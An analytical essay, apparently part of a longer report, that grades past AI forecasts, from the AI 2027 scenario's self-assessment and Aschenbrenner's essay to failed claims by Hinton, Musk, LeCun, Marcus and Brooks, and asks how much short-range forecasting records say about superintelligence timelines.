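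*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which researchers gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment website from scratch, write a song that passes for a popular musician's, and download and fine-tune a language model on its own. RE-Bench includes fine-tuning a small language model, and by the end of 2025 the best AI agent had beaten the human baseline on average across the tasks it attempted. The fine-tuning forecast looks about three years too cautious.

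### AI 2027 and its authors' changing dates

The scenario *AI 2027* is unusually easy to grade because it contains many numerical predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment by the AI Futures Project, estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace the scenario described. By this measure, a change that was predicted to take six months but took nine happened at 67% of the predicted pace.

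Individual results varied widely around the average. The authors expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, while its annualized revenue was roughly $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the authors' model, but only 0.66 times the pace on their published graph, which contained an error. They had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and now estimate the lead at two months or less.

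The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concern compute, which grew mostly as expected, so giving every prediction equal weight raises the figure to 75%. The authors chose the method that gives the lower figure because they think the hard question is what a given amount of compute will achieve. They also judged most of their verbal predictions to be on pace, but vague predictions are easier to grade generously, especially when people grade their own.

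The authors moved their dates back during 2025. Eli Lifland's median for AI as good as the top experts at nearly everything was 2031 when the scenario appeared in April, and 2035 by November. One reason was a METR trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the scenario's model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less along the way. Many others also moved their dates back. Wiblin (2026) describes how expected dates moved earlier in early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, and then moved back to later than they had been before those models came out.

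The new assumption held up for less than a year. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their predicted dates for AI at the level of top experts about a year and a half earlier. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's findings at Anthropic that AI was already speeding up progress by an amount not reached in the scenario until five months later. Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

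The forecasts moved by several years in both directions within 19 months. Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is reasonable, but swings this large show how little the available evidence narrows down the date. They also suggest caution about the November dates, since another surprising measurement could move them again.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a June 2024 essay in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. It rates three of his major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one as clearly wrong, which was that freely available models would fade.

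### Confident claims that failed

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Both deadlines have passed. Software now helps to read many scans, but American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only the reading of images. Radiologists also talk to patients and advise other doctors, so even software that read images very well wouldn't have replaced them.

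In April 2024, Elon Musk predicted that AGI, which he defined as AI smarter than the smartest human, would arrive "probably next year, within two years". In March 2026, a month before the two years were up, the best model scored 0.5% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which untrained people can learn to play. By then Musk had moved his prediction to the end of 2026 or 2027.

Anthropic made a similar forecast in an official submission to the American government in March 2025, saying it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* put the chance of this at about 6%. A little time remains, but the forecast looks unlikely to come true, given Amodei's statement on 30 November that AI could not yet build its own successor.

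Sceptics' predictions have failed just as clearly. In January 2022 Yann LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. Within about a year, language models could correctly say what happens to the object. LeCun could reply that giving the right answer in words isn't the same as having a working model of physics, but that is a weaker claim than the one he made.

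In 2023 he gave a more technical argument. If a model has a chance $e$ of going wrong at each token and can't recover, the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is right is

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this is about 0.004%, so answers of that length should almost always fail. Models now write correct proofs that are much longer. The formula assumes that any error makes the whole answer wrong, but a model trained to check its reasoning can detect and correct a mistake.

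Gary Marcus's March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* was badly wrong as a forecast of progress. He did better on reliability, which was also part of his complaint, and he correctly predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2025. To his credit, he also named tests in advance. In 2022 he offered Musk a bet that by the end of 2029 AI would manage no more than two of five things: follow a film, answer questions about a novel reliably, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a computer-checkable form. AI has made a lot of progress on the proofs, but a robot that can cook in an unfamiliar kitchen still looks distant.

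On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to grade them every New Year's Day until 2050. He was right that self-driving cars would spread much more slowly than manufacturers were promising. He also predicted that the "next big thing" after deep learning would appear between 2023 and 2027, and counted large language models as a success, which is generous because they are a form of deep learning. One of his longest-range forecasts is that no robot will seem as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048. Such a prediction can be proved wrong only if someone succeeds early, so his scorecard will tend to overstate his accuracy for decades.

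In his 2018 essay on superintelligence, Brooks was "pretty confident" that whatever made his ideas out of date would not be one of that year's hot topics. This prediction fared badly for neural networks, then the hottest topic, but better for training them to predict text, which few people at the time considered a route to general intelligence.

### Whether tests come early and effects come late

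People often sum up this record by saying that AI passes tests sooner than expected but changes the world later than expected. Epoch AI quotes Patel as saying that models get more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect advanced AI soon, but more useful at the rate predicted by people who expect it later.

Most researchers and superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. Enthusiasts were roughly right about benchmarks in 2025, though too optimistic about some of them.

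Employment data fit the second half well, but revenue contradicts it. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026), 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce, but only 14% reported a reduction a year later. Still, 39% now expect one in the coming year. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) found that more than 80% of firms had seen no effect on employment or productivity over three years. Yet even bullish forecasters underestimated revenue by half. Both findings can hold because customers can pay for a tool long before they reorganise their work around it, as factory owners did with electric motors.

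Security risks don't fit the pattern either. Forecasters in the 2025 contest gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", and OpenAI did so. But the wave of AI propaganda that Daniel Kokotajlo predicted in 2021 never came. A more accurate rule might be that effects arrive late when many organisations have to change how they work, and can arrive early when one company or user is enough. A leading AI company can mostly change how it does research without waiting for others, so slow adoption elsewhere is weak evidence that AI will be slow to take over research.

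### How much a good short-range record is worth

There is little evidence that the forecasters who have predicted best so far also give the most reliable dates for superintelligence. In the 2025 contest, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had no clear link to beliefs about long-range risk.

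Two people can agree about next year's test scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, are an example. Erdil expects benchmark scores to keep rising but thinks they are a poor guide to how close AI is to doing all human work, and his dates are decades later than Lifland's.

Suppose people who expect superintelligence around 2030 give a 60% chance to some benchmark result, and people who expect it around 2060 give 50%. If the result happens, the odds that the first group is right rather than the second rise by a factor of only 1.2. Ten such results would raise the odds about sixfold if they were independent, but benchmark scores rise together, so the true increase would be much smaller.

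Questions on which the two sides disagree sharply provide much stronger evidence about which side forecasts better. The AI Futures Project's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that, by November 2026, AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's report implied. If METR's measurement is right, it favors a forecaster who gave 20% over that model by a factor of at least five.

Kokotajlo has the best longer record. In 2021 he described the next five years of AI, and Scott Alexander judged in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that he got nearly everything right. Alexander also helped write *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge. Among Kokotajlo's misses, he expected AI to first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024, but both happened in 2022. Still, five years of mostly correct detail is good evidence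 that he understands how language models develop when people do the research. His forecasts for 2027 depend on what happens when AI does most of the research, and no forecaster has a record of predicting that.
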